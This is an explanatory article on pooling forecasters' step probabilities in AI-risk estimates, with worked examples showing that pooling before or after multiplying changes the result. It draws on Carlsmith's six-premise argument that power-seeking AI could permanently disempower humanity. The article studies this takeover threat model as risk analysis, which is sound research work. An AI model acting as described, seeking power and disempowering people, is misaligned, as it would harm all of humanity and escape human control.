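# Pooling several forecasters' step probabilities in AI risk estimates

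## Step-by-step risk estimates and panels of forecasters

A step decomposition splits an argument for some outcome into steps and gives each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives a probability for the outcome. People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) use this method because no AI system has ever disempowered humanity, which leaves them no past cases to count. But a person can hold an informed opinion on some of the steps that might lead to that outcome, such as whether companies will have strong reasons to build the relevant systems.

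Informed people disagree about the probabilities of such steps, often by a lot, so researchers put the same list of steps to several forecasters. They then pool the answers, which means combining them into a single probability or distribution. They can pool before or after multiplying the step probabilities together, and the choice usually changes the result.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

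Suppose a traveller has to change trains. On 30 of every 100 journeys the first train runs late, and on 15 of those 30 the traveller misses the connection. The probability of a missed connection *given* a late train is then 15 out of 30, or 50%. This is a conditional probability, written P(missed | late), where the upright bar reads "given". The probability that both things happen is

P(late and missed) = P(late) × P(missed | late) = 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15,

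which is the 15 journeys in 100 again. The chain rule extends this to any number of steps:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

The rule does not require the steps to be independent. The 50% already includes any effect a late train has on the connection.

People go wrong here when they use the overall probability of the later step. Suppose the traveller also misses the connection on 5 of the 70 punctual journeys, for example by going to the wrong platform. The traveller then misses it on 20 journeys in 100. Someone who multiplies 30% by this overall 20% gets 6% instead of the correct 15%. To estimate the later step properly, a forecaster has to imagine that the train is already late and answer for that case only. This is easy with trains but much harder when the condition is a state of the world decades away that the forecaster thinks unlikely.

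### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example of a step decomposition for AI risk is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as part of a project called "Worldview Investigations", but said in the post releasing it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that the views were his own and not the institution's. He later cut it to less than half its length for an Oxford University Press collection, according to *Shorter version of report on existential risk*. Philosophers still dispute the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the report as one of the leading statements of the concern, but argues that the usual defences of one underlying claim, that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, do not establish as much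 as the argument needs.

Carlsmith worries about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would let them do. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and he gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

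| Premise, in plain words | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
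| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly a drastic and lasting loss of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note putting his estimate above 10%, but he did not give new probabilities for the six premises.

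Carlsmith's probability for a premise depends on the conditions he assumes. His appendix restates the argument with three premises instead of six, dropping the separate premise about incentives. His probability for the premise about difficulty then falls from 40% to 35% because, without assuming strong incentives, he expects fewer misaligned systems to look attractive enough to deploy. The three probabilities are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, the same result as the six-premise version. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as he concedes, he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

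Carlsmith lists three ways a step decomposition can mislead even when one careful person supplies all the numbers. A forecaster may not fully take the earlier premises into account, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are, as the person who used 20% for the missed connection did. People may also be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the total whatever the subject. And the conclusion may come true by a route that skips a premise. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. The product is therefore, strictly, a lower bound on the risk of a power-seeking catastrophe, and Carlsmith would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for the routes it leaves out.

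None of this shows that fewer steps would be better. Carlsmith replies that an argument with only one or two premises can hide how many things must all go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. A forecaster who estimates the probability of catastrophe directly, without the steps, still faces the same difficulty and may just be ignoring it.

A single forecaster's estimate can also vary a good deal. When Carlsmith used low-end and then high-end values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also drew each premise's value at random from a range, which narrowed the spread somewhat, but he warned that this method missed some kinds of correlation.

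### From one forecaster to a panel

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his premises, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, later did the same. These panels produced their numbers between 2021 and 2023, so the numbers are useful here as data on pooling but are too old to serve as estimates of the risk today.

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, asking how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It published the results in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. The 10% and Carlsmith's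 figures measure different things, because the survey question sets no deadline of 2070 and does not require the AI to seek power.

The mean has moved much less than the median. It rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024, while the median doubled from 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes both 2023 figures. In both years the mean is far above the median because a minority of researchers give very high numbers. In 2024, across three wordings of the question, 26% of researchers put the chance at a quarter or more. The method of combining answers therefore affects the estimate even before any probabilities are multiplied.

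### Four pooling rules

Suppose two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no question, one giving 10% and the other 50%. Four rules for combining these probabilities come up often.

One of the four uses the odds of an event, which are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

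| Rule | Calculation on 10% and 50% | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.10 + 0.50) ÷ 2 | 30% |
| Median | midpoint of 0.10 and 0.50 | 30% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | √(0.10 × 0.50) | 22.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | √(1/9 × 1) = 1/3, which is odds of 1 to 3 | 25% |

The **arithmetic mean** is the sum of the forecasters' probabilities divided by the number of forecasters. It is a type of linear pool, a term that also covers weighted averages, in which some forecasters count for more than others.

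The **median** is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With an even number of answers, it is the midpoint of the middle two, so for two forecasters it equals the arithmetic mean. If three forecasters answer 10%, 20% and 50%, the median is 20% and the mean is 26.7%. If the forecaster at 50% moves to 95%, the mean rises to 41.7% but the median stays at 20%. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether one thinks the forecaster at 95% knows something the others don't.

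The **geometric mean of probabilities** multiplies the forecasters' probabilities and takes the root, a square root for two people or a cube root for three. Without rescaling, the pooled probabilities of an event happening and not happening can add up to less than 100%. The same two forecasters give the event 10% and 50%, which have a geometric mean of 22.4%. They give 90% and 50% to the event not happening, which have a geometric mean of 67.1%. The total is about 89%.

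Rescaling cures this. Divide 22.4 by 89.4 and the answer is 25%, exactly what the **geometric mean of odds** gives, and the agreement is no accident. The logarithmic pool is the name for the general procedure: take the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes, then rescale so that they sum to one. The geometric mean of odds is the logarithmic pool for a question with only two outcomes. (Some writers speak of averaging the log odds, which is the same operation, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.)

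The geometric mean of odds gives extreme answers more weight than the arithmetic mean of probabilities does. In an example from *Aggregating forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person gives rain an 80% chance and another gives it 99%. Those are odds of 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and their geometric mean corresponds to a probability of 95.2%, while the arithmetic mean is 89.5%. Near zero, the geometric mean of odds gives the lower result. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, it gives about 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. A single forecast of 0% makes the result of either geometric rule zero, whatever the other forecasters say.

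People still disagree about which rule is right for forecasts. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the post that the case of 10% and 1% comes from, describes the geometric mean of odds as a popular answer but argues for the arithmetic mean instead.

### Pool-first, multiply-first and the direct estimate

A researcher can skip the steps and ask each forecaster for a direct estimate of the probability of the final outcome. The researcher pools these estimates only once, so there is no choice between pooling before or after multiplying. A forecaster's direct estimate may differ from the product of their step probabilities. They may have made one of the mistakes Carlsmith lists, or they may be counting routes to the outcome that the steps leave out, as Carlsmith did when he added the extra point or two.

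If the researcher keeps the steps, each forecaster gives a step probability for each one, conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. In the earlier train journey example, two people who know the line, Ana and Ben, each give their step probabilities.

| | Train runs late | Connection missed, given a late train | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Ben | 10% | 20% | 2% |

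Pooling first means combining the forecasters' answers to each step and then multiplying the pooled steps. With the arithmetic mean, the pooled chance of a late train is 30% and the pooled chance of a missed connection given a late train is 50%, so the product is 15%. Multiplying first means calculating each forecaster's product and then combining the products. Ana's 40% and Ben's 2% average to 21%.

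The two orders give different results even though both use the same four numbers, averaging rule and chain rule, and neither contains an arithmetic error.

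## Why the order of averaging and multiplying changes the answer

For the train journey, pooling first gave 15% and multiplying first gave 21%. The results differ because Ana gave the higher answer on both steps, and averaging each step separately discards that information.

### The covariance identity

Take a panel of any size and two steps. Person i gives the first step a probability pᵢ, and gives the second step, assuming the first has happened, a probability qᵢ. Write each answer as the panel's average plus that person's deviation from it:

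pᵢ = mean(p) + aᵢ and qᵢ = mean(q) + bᵢ.

Person i's own product is then

pᵢqᵢ = mean(p) × mean(q) + mean(p) × bᵢ + mean(q) × aᵢ + aᵢbᵢ.

Now average this over the panel. The two middle terms vanish, because deviations from an average always sum to zero, and what remains is

mean(pq) = mean(p) × mean(q) + cov(p, q).

The last term is the panel covariance, the average of aᵢbᵢ. It measures how far the people who give high numbers on one step also give high numbers on the other. The left-hand side is the multiply-first answer and mean(p) × mean(q) is the pool-first answer, so the gap between the two orders is exactly the panel covariance. (Anyone checking this in a spreadsheet needs the covariance that divides by the number of people. The version that divides by one fewer, which statisticians use for samples, comes out too large.)

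On the train journey, Ana is 20 points above the average on the first step and 30 above on the second, and Ben is below it by the same amounts. Multiplying each forecaster's two deviations gives 0.06 for both, which is the six-point gap between the two answers.

A starker pair makes the effect easier to see. Ann thinks both steps very likely and Ben (a different Ben) thinks both very unlikely.

| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Own product |
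|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

Suppose one forecaster gives each of two steps a 90% probability and another gives each step 10%. Averaging first gives 50% for each step, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. Multiplying first gives 81% for one forecaster and 1% for the other, which average to 41%. The 16-point difference is the covariance between the two steps' probabilities across forecasters. Each forecaster is 40 points from the average, on the same side for both steps, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

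Multiply-first gives the higher answer when the covariance is positive, pool-first gives the higher answer when it is negative, and the two agree when it is zero. As an example of negative covariance, suppose Ann had said 90% and then 10%, and Ben 10% and then 90%. Each of their products would be 9%, so multiply-first would give 9%, while pool-first would still give 25%.

The size of the gap depends on how much people disagree as well as on whether their disagreements line up. The gap equals the covariance between the two sets of answers, which can never exceed the product of their standard deviations. If Ann had said 55% for both steps and Ben 45%, their disagreements would still line up perfectly, but multiplying first would give 25.25% and averaging first would give 25%, so the order would hardly matter.

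The problem also arises when the probabilities are small. Engineers who assess nuclear plants face it when a plant has two pumps of the same model and nobody is sure how reliable the model is. Suppose pumps of this model have either a 9% or a 1% chance of failing on demand, with both values equally plausible, and that the two pumps fail independently once the value is fixed. The average chance of failure is 5%, and squaring it gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 0.41%, the average of the two squared values, 0.81% and 0.01%. The error is only 0.16 percentage points, but the true risk is 1.64 times the calculated one, the same ratio as for Ann and Ben.

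### Longer chains

With more than two steps, the identity applies again at each new step. Let r be a person's running product over the steps so far and s that person's answer to the next one. Then

mean(rs) = mean(r) × mean(s) + cov(r, s).

Each step thus adds a covariance between the new answers and the running products, and it also multiplies the gap left by earlier steps by its own average. For three steps with answers p, q and s, the whole expression is

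mean(pqs) = mean(p) × mean(q) × mean(s) + cov(p, q) × mean(s) + cov(pq, s).

If Ann gives a third step a 90% probability and Ben gives it 10%, the three terms are 0.125, 0.08 and 0.16. They add up to 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% we get by pooling first. The table continues the pattern.

| Number of steps | Pool-first | Multiply-first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 1.6 |
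| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 32.8% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.6% | 17 |

Pool-first halves the answer at every step. With multiply-first, Ben's product soon contributes almost nothing, so the average settles near half of Ann's product, which shrinks by only a tenth per step. The gap in percentage points is widest at four steps, but the ratio between the two answers keeps growing after that. The order can therefore matter a lot in a six-step argument like Carlsmith's, if a panel disagrees the way Ann and Ben do.

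If no two steps have correlated answers across the panel, the order of averaging and multiplying makes no difference with two steps, but it still can with three. Suppose one of four forecasters answers 90% to all three steps, and each of the others answers 90% to a different single step and 10% to the other two. The covariance between any two steps is zero, and every step averages 50%, so pooling first and then multiplying gives 12.5%. But the four forecasters' products are 72.9%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.9%, which average 18.9%. The safe check is to multiply each forecaster's answers, average the products, and compare the result with the pool-first figure.

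### The correct pooled conditional

The gap can also be traced to one wrong number, the 50% that pool-first uses for the probability of the second step given the first. Suppose Ann and Ben each represent their beliefs as 100 equally likely futures. The first step happens in 90 of Ann's futures and 10 of Ben's, and both steps happen in 81 of Ann's and 1 of Ben's. A researcher who trusts the two equally can combine all 200 futures. The first step happens in 100 of them, and the second step follows in 82 of those 100, so the pooled probability of the second step given the first is 82%.

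In symbols, the pooled probability that both steps happen is the average of pᵢqᵢ, and the pooled probability of the first step is the average of pᵢ. Dividing one by the other, the number of people cancels and leaves

pooled P(step 2 | step 1) = sum(pᵢqᵢ) / sum(pᵢ).

This is an average of the second answers, weighted by the probability each person gave to the first step. Ann's answer counts for 90% and Ben's for 10%, so the result is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. Multiplying this by the pooled 50% for the first step gives back 41%, so multiply-first satisfies the chain rule when it uses the correct conditional probability. The simple average is off by cov(p, q) / mean(p), which here is 0.16 / 0.5, or 32 percentage points.

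For the train journey, the weights are 50 to 10 in Ana's favour, so the pooled chance of a missed connection after a late train is 70%, rather than the simple average of 50%.

Longer chains work the same way, with each person's answer weighted by the product of their earlier answers. By the third step the weights are 81 to 1 in Ann's favor, and the pooled conditional rises to 89%. The starting weights can also be unequal. If the researcher trusts Ben three times as much as Ann, the pooled first step is 30%. Ann contributes 22.5 of those 30 points, so her answer still gets three-quarters of the weight on the second step. The pooled conditional is 70% and the product is 21%, compared with 9% for pool-first with the same starting weights.

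### Learning whose view the earlier steps support

Ben should count for little on the second step because its probability is conditional on the first step happening, which Ann expected and Ben did not. Assuming that the first step happened therefore also means assuming that Ann forecast it better than Ben.

The formula is a special case of one that statisticians use for combining prior distributions. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, consider analysts who share a statistical model but start from different priors. Updating a linear pool of those priors on data gives a linear pool of the analysts' updated beliefs, with new weights. Each new weight is the old weight multiplied by the probability that analyst had given to the data, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. Evans and Guo show that these weights follow from Bayes' rule if the choice of analyst is treated as an unknown,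 with the old weights as its prior probabilities. In their reading, a weight measures how well an analyst's prior represents reasonable beliefs compared with the others. It does not have to be the probability that the analyst is right, so this reading also suits a panel in which probably no one is right.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, illustrates the intuition with a thought experiment in which two experts, Alice and Bob, assess a possible disease outbreak. Alice gives 90% to no outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. A decision-maker who trusts both experts equally and hears only these updated opinions has to give each possibility 50%. One who also heard the original opinions knows that Alice thought an outbreak unlikely,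 and should give Bob's view more weight. With an equally weighted linear pool of the original opinions, the chance of a mild outbreak, given that there is one, is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

A researcher who pools by step is in the same position as the first decision-maker, but has less excuse, because the forecasters' answers to the first step are in the same spreadsheet.

Not everyone accepts that updating should change the weights. External Bayesianity is the requirement that the pooled opinion be the same whether people update before or after pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend it for groups whose members all have the same information. If a pooling rule fails this requirement, someone can steer the group's opinion by choosing when to release a fact. The linear pool fails it, and *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this among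 the objections to linear pooling, crediting the point to Norman Dalkey in 1975. The paper adds that the conflict arises at least when the pooler uses the same weights before and after the evidence comes in, as pool-first does.

Yang thinks the requirement is too strong. He would require pooling and updating to give the same result in either order only when the experts already agree on the probability of every possibility outside the event they learn about. In that case, they all gave the event the same probability, so its occurrence is no evidence of who is more credible. Under some standard conditions, including that the group's preferences respect unanimous preferences and show no aversion to ambiguity, the linear pool is the only rule that meets this weaker requirement.

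That dispute is about whether to use the arithmetic mean at all, and other rules produce gaps of their own. It does little to support applying the arithmetic mean step by step. Giving forecasters equal weights on every step assumes, without argument, a substantive claim about them: that being right about the first step is no sign of being right about the second. This may well be true of some panels. Ann, for example, may know a lot about chip prices and nothing about politics.

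### Two things called correlation

Conditional step probabilities account for dependence between the steps, but not for the tendency of forecasters who give a high probability for one step to give high probabilities for the others. A common defence of pooling by step, that conditional probabilities already take care of correlation, confuses these two kinds of correlation.

The first is dependence between events within one person's beliefs. As with the late train and the missed connection, that person's conditional probability already accounts for the dependence, so the product of their probabilities needs no correction. Carlsmith feared that forecasters might fail to imagine the earlier step properly. If that happens, the error is in their own answers, and no pooling method can be relied on to undo it.

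Panel covariance is a property of the group, so it can be large even when every member thinks the steps are independent. Suppose Ann gives each of two steps a 90% chance, Ben gives each 10%, and both consider the steps independent. Their average probability that both steps happen is 41%, but multiplying their average of 50% for each step gives only 25%. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that linear pooling can fail to preserve independence that everyone on the panel accepts, and some consider this another objection to the method. Dietrich and List are less troubled. They doubt that a group should preserve accidental independence, and would ask it to preserve only independence that reflects causal structure.

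Two events can also be strongly dependent when the panel covariance is zero. Suppose every forecaster gives a 30% chance of a late train, a 50% chance of a missed connection if the train is late, and about a 7% chance of one if the train is on time. The covariance is zero because nobody disagrees, and pool-first correctly gives a 15% chance of both a late train and a missed connection.

The law of total covariance puts both sources into one equation. If A and B are the two events, then in the pooled distribution

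cov(A, B) = average of the members' own cov(A, B) + covariance across members of P(A) and P(B).

For Ann and Ben, with the steps independent in each one's mind, the first term is zero and the second is 0.16. For the unanimous panel the first term is 0.15 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.09 and the second is zero. (The last term of the equation uses each person's overall probability for B. It equals the panel covariance of the step probabilities when each member treats the steps as independent, as Ann and Ben do here.)

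Step probabilities can covary across a panel for good or bad reasons. A forecaster who expects institutions to handle new technology badly may give high probabilities both to the deployment of dangerous systems and to the failure to contain them. Another forecaster may simply like high numbers. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the reason for the covariance might affect whether one wants to keep its effect.

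### What pool-first loses

The averages for each step do not show which answers came from the same person. If Ann gives 90% for both steps and Ben gives 10% for both, the average for each step is 50%. The averages are the same for a panel where one person gives 90% then 10% and the other gives 10% then 90%. Pool-first gives 25% for both panels, but multiply-first gives 41% for the first and 9% for the second. If a study publishes only its average for each step, readers cannot work out which kind of panel it had.

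Multiplying the averages pairs each forecaster's first answer with every forecaster's second answer. The product of 50% and 50% is 25%, which is the average of four products: Ann's first answer with Ann's second (81%), Ann's with Ben's (9%), Ben's with Ann's (9%), and Ben's with Ben's (1%). The two 9% products combine answers from different people, so they represent neither forecaster's view. With twelve forecasters and two steps, only 12 of the 144 combinations would take both answers from the same person.

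Pooling by step may look harmless because averaging one question at a time has a respectable basis. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines the marginalization property, under which the pooled probability of an event is the same whether one pools people's complete distributions or only their probabilities for that event. The linear pool has this property. Dietrich and List point out that this lets a climate panel split a complicated problem into simple ones by settling its probability for one event, then for the next.

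The probability of step two given step one is a ratio: the probability that both steps happen divided by the probability that step one happens. An average of such ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. A researcher can still go one question at a time by averaging the running products, each of which is the probability of a single event, that every step so far happens. For Ann and Ben, these averages over three steps are 50%, 41% and 36.5%. Dividing each by the one before gives pooled conditionals of 82% and 89%.

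*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) goes further and disputes that the marginalization property is a virtue. In its example, a Mr. X wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and asks two professors he doesn't know. Because he suspects that many professors are eccentric, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If either professor gives that any positive probability, Mr. X will ignore that professor's opinion about the residence. Pooling only the residence answers discards the information he would use to decide whom to ignore. The same objection is fair against multiply-first if the researcher fixes equal weights before looking at anyone's answers, because multiply-first keeps each person's answers together but provides no way to distinguish a well-informed outlier from a crank.

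Pool-first gives the same answer as multiplying first when all members of a panel agree on one of two steps, however much they disagree about the other. If they agree on the first step, their answers on the second get equal weight, so the simple average is correct. If they agree on the second, the weights make no difference because every answer is the same. The covariance is zero in both cases. For example, if Ann is at 90% and Ben at 10% on the first step, and both are at 60% on the second, their products are 54% and 6%, which average 30%, and 50% × 60% is also 30%. In a longer chain, agreement on a single step is not enough. If Ann and Ben agree on the middle step of three, but Ann is at 90% and Ben at 10% on both the first and last, the middle step scales both the pool-first and multiply-first answers down by the same factor, so the multiply-first answer is still 1.64 times the pool-first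 one.

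## How the gap depends on the pooling rule

The covariance identity holds for the arithmetic mean. Under most other rules, the two orders still give different results, but the gap differs in size and is sometimes in the opposite direction. The table gives the results for Ann, who puts both steps at 90%, and Ben, who puts both at 10%.

| Rule | Pool-first | Multiply-first |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25% | 41% |
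| Median | 25% | 41% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 17.2% |
| Logarithmic pool over three end states | 25% | 18.75% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities, not rescaled | 9% | 9% |

### Ann and Ben under each rule

The previous section worked out both answers for the arithmetic mean, and with two forecasters the median is the same thing.

To pool by the geometric mean of odds, we convert Ann's 90% on each step to odds of 9 and Ben's 10% to odds of 1/9. Their geometric mean is 1, or 50%, so pooling first again gives 25% for both steps. Multiplying first gives 81% for Ann and 1% for Ben, which are odds of 0.81/0.19 = 4.263 and 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101. The geometric mean of these odds is √(4.263 × 0.0101) = 0.2075, which is a probability of 0.2075/1.2075 = 17.2%. Multiplying first now gives a lower answer than pooling first, even though the panel covariance is still positive and has not changed.

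The logarithmic pool needs a full set of exclusive outcomes. A two-step argument can end in three ways.

| End state | Ann | Ben | Geometric mean | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 fails | 10% | 90% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Step 1 happens, step 2 fails | 9% | 9% | 9% | 18.75% |
| Both happen | 81% | 1% | 9% | 18.75% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

Ann and Ben both give the middle row's end state 9%, but its pooled probability is about twice that, because rescaling raises every row to make up for the 52% lost in the first and last rows.

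The raw geometric mean gives √(0.81 × 0.01) = 9% for the products. It gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30% for each step, and 30% × 30% is also 9%. The two orders always agree under this rule, for any panel and any number of steps, because the root of a product is the product of the roots:

(p₁q₁ × … × pₙqₙ)^(1/n) = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) × (q₁ × … × qₙ)^(1/n).

The geometric mean therefore removes the gap, but the numbers it gives are not probabilities. Ann gives 19% to the event that the two steps do not both happen, and Ben gives it 99%. The geometric mean of these is 43.4%. A researcher using this rule would report a 9% risk of catastrophe and a 43.4% chance of avoiding it, which add up to 52.4% instead of 100%.

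### Where the rescaling happens

All the geometric answers start from the same 9%, and differ only in what the researcher divides it by.

| Outcomes rescaled together | Divisor | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9% |
| "Both happen" and "not both" | 0.09 + 0.434 = 0.524 | 17.2% |
| The three end states | 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.48 | 18.75% |
| Each step on its own | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 25% |

The order of these four answers is the same for every panel. If g is the geometric mean across forecasters, then g(x) + g(y) is at most g(x + y) for any two lists of positive numbers x and y, with equality only when the lists are proportional. Splitting an outcome into parts therefore never increases its total, so the second divisor is at least as large as the third. The third exceeds the fourth by g(1 − p) × (1 − g(q) − g(1 − q)), which is never negative.

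With the geometric mean of odds, multiplying each forecaster's step probabilities before pooling never gives a higher answer than pooling each step first. With the arithmetic mean, either order can give the higher answer, depending on the sign of the panel covariance. Agreement on one of two steps closes the gap under the arithmetic mean, but not necessarily under the geometric mean of odds. For example, suppose Ann puts the first step at 90%, Ben puts it at 10%, and both put the second at 60%. Pooling each step first gives 30%, while multiplying first gives products of 54% and 6%, which pool to 21.5%.

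Over a chain of six steps, the choice of pooling rule matters more than most disagreements between forecasters. Averaging Ann's and Ben's products gives 26.6%, pooling their probabilities for each step before multiplying gives 1.6%, and taking the geometric mean of the odds of their products gives 0.11%. The highest result is about 250 times the lowest.

### The list of outcomes and the last step

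Suppose the researcher also asks how likely the second step would be if the first failed, and Ann still says 90% and Ben 10%. There are now four outcomes: both steps, only the first, only the second, and neither. The geometric mean of Ann's and Ben's probabilities is 9% for each outcome, so the logarithmic pool gives each one 25%. The extra question has raised the pooled risk from 18.75% to 25%, even though the catastrophe cannot occur if the first step fails.

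Splitting the catastrophe has the opposite effect. Suppose it could happen quickly or slowly, and given that both steps happen, Ann thinks the quick way is 90% likely and Ben thinks the slow way is 90% likely. If the last of the three end states is split in two this way, each half has a geometric mean of 2.7%, and the pooled risk is 5.4/44.4, or about 12%. The linear pool stays at 41% however the end states are divided.

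*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this objection with an example of three experts and three exclusive events, A, B and C, one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds then gives each event 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but someone replying under the post points out that the probability of A then depends on whether anyone asked about B and C, and that asking can only raise it. This is a strange property for a risk estimate, because a researcher who knows that a further question will raise the estimate, whatever the experts reply, should already have given a higher one.

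The logarithmic pool does agree with pool-first on one number. In the table of end states, "both happen" and "step 2 fails" come out equal, so the pooled probability of the second step given the first is 50%, exactly the geometric mean of the two forecasters' conditional odds. The reason is that rescaling cancels from the ratio of two end states, and so does each person's probability for the first step:

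pᵢqᵢ / (pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) = qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ).

The cancellation doesn't happen for earlier steps. "Step 1 happens" covers two end states, whose pooled probabilities are added. Its pooled odds are therefore the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds on step 1, times g(q) + g(1 − q). For Ann and Ben that factor is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so their disagreement about step 2 lowers the pooled odds of step 1 from 1 to 0.6, and its probability from 50% to 37.5%. Multiplying 37.5% by the 50% for step 2 gives 18.75% again.

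Each of these quantities is calculated from the answers for a single step, so the logarithmic pool over the three end states ignores panel covariance. If Ann said 90% for the first step and 10% for the second, and Ben said the reverse, this pool would still give 18.75%, while the arithmetic mean of the products would fall from 41% to 9%.

### Medians

The median of the forecasters' products can be higher or lower than the product of the median step probabilities, and the covariance between steps across the panel does not determine which. The two panels below, each with three forecasters, illustrate this.

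| | Panel A: answers | Product | Panel B: answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90%, 50% | 45% | 10%, 50% | 5% |
| Second forecaster | 50%, 90% | 45% | 50%, 10% | 5% |
| Third forecaster | 10%, 10% | 1% | 90%, 90% | 81% |
| Median | 50%, 50% | 45% | 50%, 50% | 5% |

Both panels have a median of 50% on each step, so taking the medians first and then multiplying them gives 25% for both. They also have the same positive covariance, and the arithmetic mean of the products is 30.3% in both. But multiplying first and then taking the median gives 45% for panel A and 5% for panel B.

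The median can also show no gap when the arithmetic mean shows a clear one. If a third forecaster joins Ann and Ben and gives 50% for both steps, the three products are 81%, 25% and 1%. Their median is 25%, the same as pooling first. This happens in any odd-sized panel whose members rank in the same order on every step, because the same person gives the median on each step and has the median product. That consistent ranking also produces a clear gap under the arithmetic mean (here, 35.7% when multiplying first and 25% when pooling first). A researcher can therefore infer very little about the panel from finding no gap under the median.

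### Marginalisation and the linear pool

Much of the theory of pooling consists of proofs that only one rule, or none, meets a short list of reasonable requirements. Under the marginalisation property, explained in the previous section, the pooled probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* credits Kevin McConway (1981) and Carl Wagner (1982) with showing that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that has this property, preserves any view that everyone shares, and always turns coherent opinions into a coherent result.

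To sketch the proof, let f be the function that turns people's probabilities for an event into the pooled one. If A and B cannot both happen, the pooled probability of "A or B" must be the sum of the pooled probabilities of A and B, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where x and y are the lists of people's probabilities for A and for B. A function with values between 0 and 1 can satisfy this for all such lists only if it is a weighted sum. If everyone gives an event probability 1, the pooled probability must also be 1, so the weights add to one. With just two outcomes the argument fails, because the only requirement is that f(x) and f(1 − x) add to one, which the geometric mean of odds satisfies.

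A two-step argument has three end states, so the theorem applies. Taking the geometric mean of Ann's and Ben's odds for each end state separately gives probabilities of 50%, 9% and 17.2%, which add up to 76%.

*Consensus in Motion* (2025) extends the characterisation of linear pooling to every agenda, meaning every list of propositions to pool, that is not nested. A nested agenda consists of a chain of propositions, each entailing the next, and their negations. For example, "steps one and two happen" entails "step one happens". The result therefore doesn't apply to a researcher who pools only these running products. In that case, the geometric mean of odds gives 50% for step one and 17.2% for both steps, which are consistent. A conflict appears if the researcher also asks how likely the argument is to stop after step one, because subtraction gives 32.8% but both forecasters say 9%.

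Dietrich and List (2013) relax the requirement differently. They divide events into basic and derivative ones, pool the probabilities of the basic events first, and let the results constrain the rest. Under various assumptions, this still leads to linear pooling on the basic events, or at least to one common pooling function for all of them. Their approach does not justify pool-first, because it pools the probabilities of events, and every step probability after the first is a ratio of two such probabilities.

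### External Bayesianity and the logarithmic pool

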